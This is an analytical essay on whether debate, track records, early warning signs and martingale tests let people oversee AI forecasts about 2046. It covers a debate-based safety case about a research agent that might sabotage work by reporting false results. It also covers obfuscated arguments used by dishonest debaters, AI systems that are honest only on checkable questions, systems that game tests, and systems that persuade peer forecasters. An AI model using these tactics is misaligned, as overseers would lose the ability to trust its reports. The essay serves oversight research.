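Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Verdicts after that message matched those after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help as much as debate did, so the improvement came from independent criticism and not just from more text. For judging a single answer, one independent critique may be almost as good as a debate and take much less work.

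### Applying these conditions to a 20-year forecast

Suppose an AI adviser tells a government that it need not build new nuclear power stations, because by 2046 batteries will be cheap enough to cover long periods without wind or sun. The adviser argues that battery prices have been falling by 8% a year and will keep falling at that rate, which would put them at about 19% of today's level in 2046 (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19).

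A critic can help with much of this. It might point out that the price data start in an unusually expensive year, or that the adviser left out the cost of installation. The judge can look up the data, redo the arithmetic and ask an engineer how much storage two weeks without wind would require.

The argument fails at the claim that prices will keep falling at the same rate. If they fall by 5% a year instead, they will be at 36% of today's level in 2046, nearly twice what the adviser predicts. The critic can say that 5% is more realistic, and the judge can check the precedents it cites, but the judge can't determine which rate is right from any document or calculation available today.

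It is also hard to show that the critic knows more than the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between them before relying on debate. They could measure it because they knew the right answers. The government could compare critic and judge on next year's battery prices, but it would have to assume that any advantage holds over 20 years. Expertise alone doesn't show who the better critic is. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts made better short-range forecasts about AI than superforecasters did, but climate experts made worse ones about climate technology.

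### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can fail even when both debaters know the answer, if the dishonest one uses an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows at least one of these statements is false but can't say which.

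If only one of ten ranges contains a factor, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-ten chance of picking it. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten more. After three rounds, the opponent has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of having picked the range with the factor every time. In the other 999 cases, the judge sees an opponent who challenged a true statement and lost.

A long report about 2046 could have the same structure even if nobody intends to deceive. A critic may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because similar forecasts have usually failed, but be unable to say which of 200 assumptions is wrong. A judge who expects the critic to name the faulty step will side with the report.

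### What prover–estimator debate proves and assumes

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors propose different rules to deal with this. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judges a subclaim directly. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

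The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, so it gains very little from hiding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win this game whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator strategy keeps the prover's average winnings low and needs only modestly more computing power than the prover uses. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which some of the researchers found and corrected.

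The proof shows that the estimator's strategy exists but doesn't give a way to find it, because the construction uses the right answers. The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so the verdict in any single debate can still be wrong. The result is also a mathematical proof, not an experiment with AI models.

A suitable argument has to meet demanding conditions. The prover must know the answer to every subclaim, and the human must be able to judge the last one correctly. The argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about its parts produce only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

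probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4.

A chain of ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step breaks the chain. Detailed scenarios have this structure, which is the least stable one that ten subclaims can have. The number of debates needed before training produces a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, the drug argument needs about 64 debates and the ten-step chain about 1,000.

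These rules err on the side of rejecting arguments. A developer that can't give a stable argument that its system is safe loses the debate, even if the system is safe. That is a sensible default for a dangerous technology, but losing is not evidence that the system is dangerous. A forecast about 2046 fails the most basic condition, because no human can yet judge whether battery prices will fall by 8% a year until then.

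### From winning debates to a safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outlined one in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their case has four main premises:

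1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will stay mostly honest while people use it, because its training continues.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

The second premise requires persuasiveness to track truth. According to Elasky and his co-authors, the case depends on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about obfuscated arguments and about how training explores and converges. Their experiment tested only the much narrower question of whether debate makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, including Irving, say the outline still has many gaps.

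The last three premises are harder to meet for long-range advice. An agent can honestly report what it expects in 2046 and still be wrong. Continued training requires someone to keep judging the agent's new answers, but nobody can tell whether a 20-year forecast was right a month after it is made. A software project can tolerate an occasional faulty change if tests catch it, but a government that acts on one mistaken forecast may not discover the mistake until it has spent the money.

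### Track records on short questions

Judging the argument is not enough, so an overseer could also check how accurate the system's past forecasts were. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its regularly updated test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model had 0.101. A linear extrapolation suggested that AI would catch up in about November 2026. AI models have improved quickly since then, so the best may well have matched superforecasters on short-range questions by now.

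An AI system can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, so it can build a much larger record than any person has. An overseer can use that record to check how often its 90% forecasts come true and which subjects it forecasts worst. But related questions, such as who will win each state in an election, add less information than their number suggests.

Good short-range forecasts are a reason to trust a system's judgment about current trends, but less of a reason to trust its judgment about how long those trends will last. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 outcomes had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. An AI system might also forecast honestly on questions that will soon resolve and dishonestly on those that won't, and its record on short-range questions would look the same as an honest system's.

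AI allows one test that researchers can't run on people. They could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it about 2015 and score the answers immediately. The model would have no hindsight, unlike a person who rereads a forecast from 1990. But it would be trained on much less text than today's systems, and a few later documents included by mistake could spoil the result.

### Early signs

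Overseers can also ask the system what it expects to see in the next few years if its forecast is right. In the battery example, prices after five years will be about 66% of today's level if they fall by 8% a year, and 77% if they fall by 5%. That difference is large enough to notice while the government still has time to build something else, although a trend that holds for five years may not continue.

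Suppose an overseer gives a 10% chance that a line of AI development will lead to a disaster by 2046. A warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the disaster is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the overseer should raise their estimate to about 18%. If it doesn't, they should lower it to about 6%. The sign is useful, but neither result comes close to settling whether the disaster will happen, and the 60% and 30% are themselves judgments about the distant future.

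People can also disagree about whether a sign has appeared, such as whether AI has reached Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Overseers can reduce such disagreement by agreeing in advance on what will count, as forecasting tournaments do.

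### Scoring forecasts against other people's answers

Organisers can reward long-range forecasters for predicting what another group will say, as they did in the 2022 tournament. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully now, provided they expect the other group to think carefully too.

This reward depends on the other group's forecasts, not on the outcome. If the penalty is the squared gap between a person's answer and the other group's median, the best answer is the median that person expects. An expert who believes the chance of extinction is 3% but expects the other group's median to be 0.4% can expect to score best by answering 0.4%. Organisers can ask separately for the expert's own belief, but the reward doesn't depend on that answer.

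The method is riskier for training AI. A system that can persuade the other forecasters can raise its score by moving them toward its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. Keeping the groups apart prevents this, but two groups misled by the same persuasive book will still make the same mistake. A high score for a forecast about 2046 can show that the forecast matches informed opinion in 2026, but informed opinion has been wrong before.

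### Testing for predictable changes of mind

A reasoner's probability today should already reflect any change they expect later, a rule that mathematicians call the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no outcomes. They recorded an AI model's belief before and after it reasoned about many questions, then fitted a straight line:

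change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

If the score, M, is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% probability will gain six percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%. This means the model is strengthening its initial opinions, regardless of the question.

He and his co-authors tested six AI models on forecasts, controversial opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. M averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for controversial opinions. Telling the models to think critically reduced the overall average only slightly.

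On forecasts, reasoning with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. Step-by-step reasoning with a score near zero had a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, while reasoning with a score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The researchers did not find the same link for academic papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a poor measure of quality.

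Each model also debated a copy of itself. When the models debated forecasts, none of the 18 scores was clearly different from zero. That is encouraging, but the scores varied widely, and on academic papers debate usually produced higher scores than reasoning alone. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they did not search for new evidence as they reasoned.

An overseer could run this test today on a system's forecasts about 2046. It would reveal a system whose reasoning just reinforces its initial forecasts, but it can't show whether those forecasts were any good. A system that never revises its forecasts gets a perfect score of zero, and so does one that raises every forecast by ten points, because the constant absorbs the change. As with consistency checks, a system could also learn to pass the test without forecasting better.

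The same idea applies to written safety arguments. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". One increase doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since new evidence should sometimes raise an estimate. But if the rating rose in every report, readers could predict the next rise, and the current rating would be too low.

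### AI help for human forecasters

AI can also help people make their own forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six questions that resolved within months. Some could consult a GPT-4 assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24–28% more accurate than people with an older model that gave no forecasts.

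Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, partly because of one unusual question. Without that question, accuracy improved by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. People still gained from an assistant designed to mislead them, perhaps because it supplied facts or made them think for longer. Improved accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an assistant's advice is sound.

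Someone with an AI assistant can look for precedents and test assumptions about 2046 much faster than someone working alone. But results on six short-range questions can't show that the resulting long-range forecast will be better. If the assistant and the AI adviser come from the same developer, they may also make the same mistakes.

### The case for using debate anyway

Supporters of debate can reply that this standard is too strict. People will have to act on AI advice about the distant future whatever method they use, so debate only has to work better than unaided judgment. Experiments with human judges give some evidence that it does, at least on questions with known answers.

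That standard is fair, but it should include confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose an unaided judge is right 55% of the time and reports 55% confidence, for an expected Brier score of about 0.25. If a debate makes the judge right 60% of the time but 80% confident, the score worsens to (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. The judge is right more often but may make worse decisions because of the overconfidence. Training judges on short-range questions with quick feedback could help prevent this, if what they learn carries over to long-range forecasts.

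A second reply is that overseers can use debate only for the claims they can check and treat the rest of the forecast as uncertain. Suppose the adviser's case depends on five independent factual claims. If debate raises the reliability of each from 80% to 90%, the chance that all five are right rises from 33% to 59%.

If the price trend has a 50% chance of lasting until 2046, however, the chance that the whole argument holds rises only from 16% to 30%, and even perfect debates about the facts could not raise it above 50%. A government that knows this can build some of the power stations now and decide on the rest after seeing five more years of battery prices.
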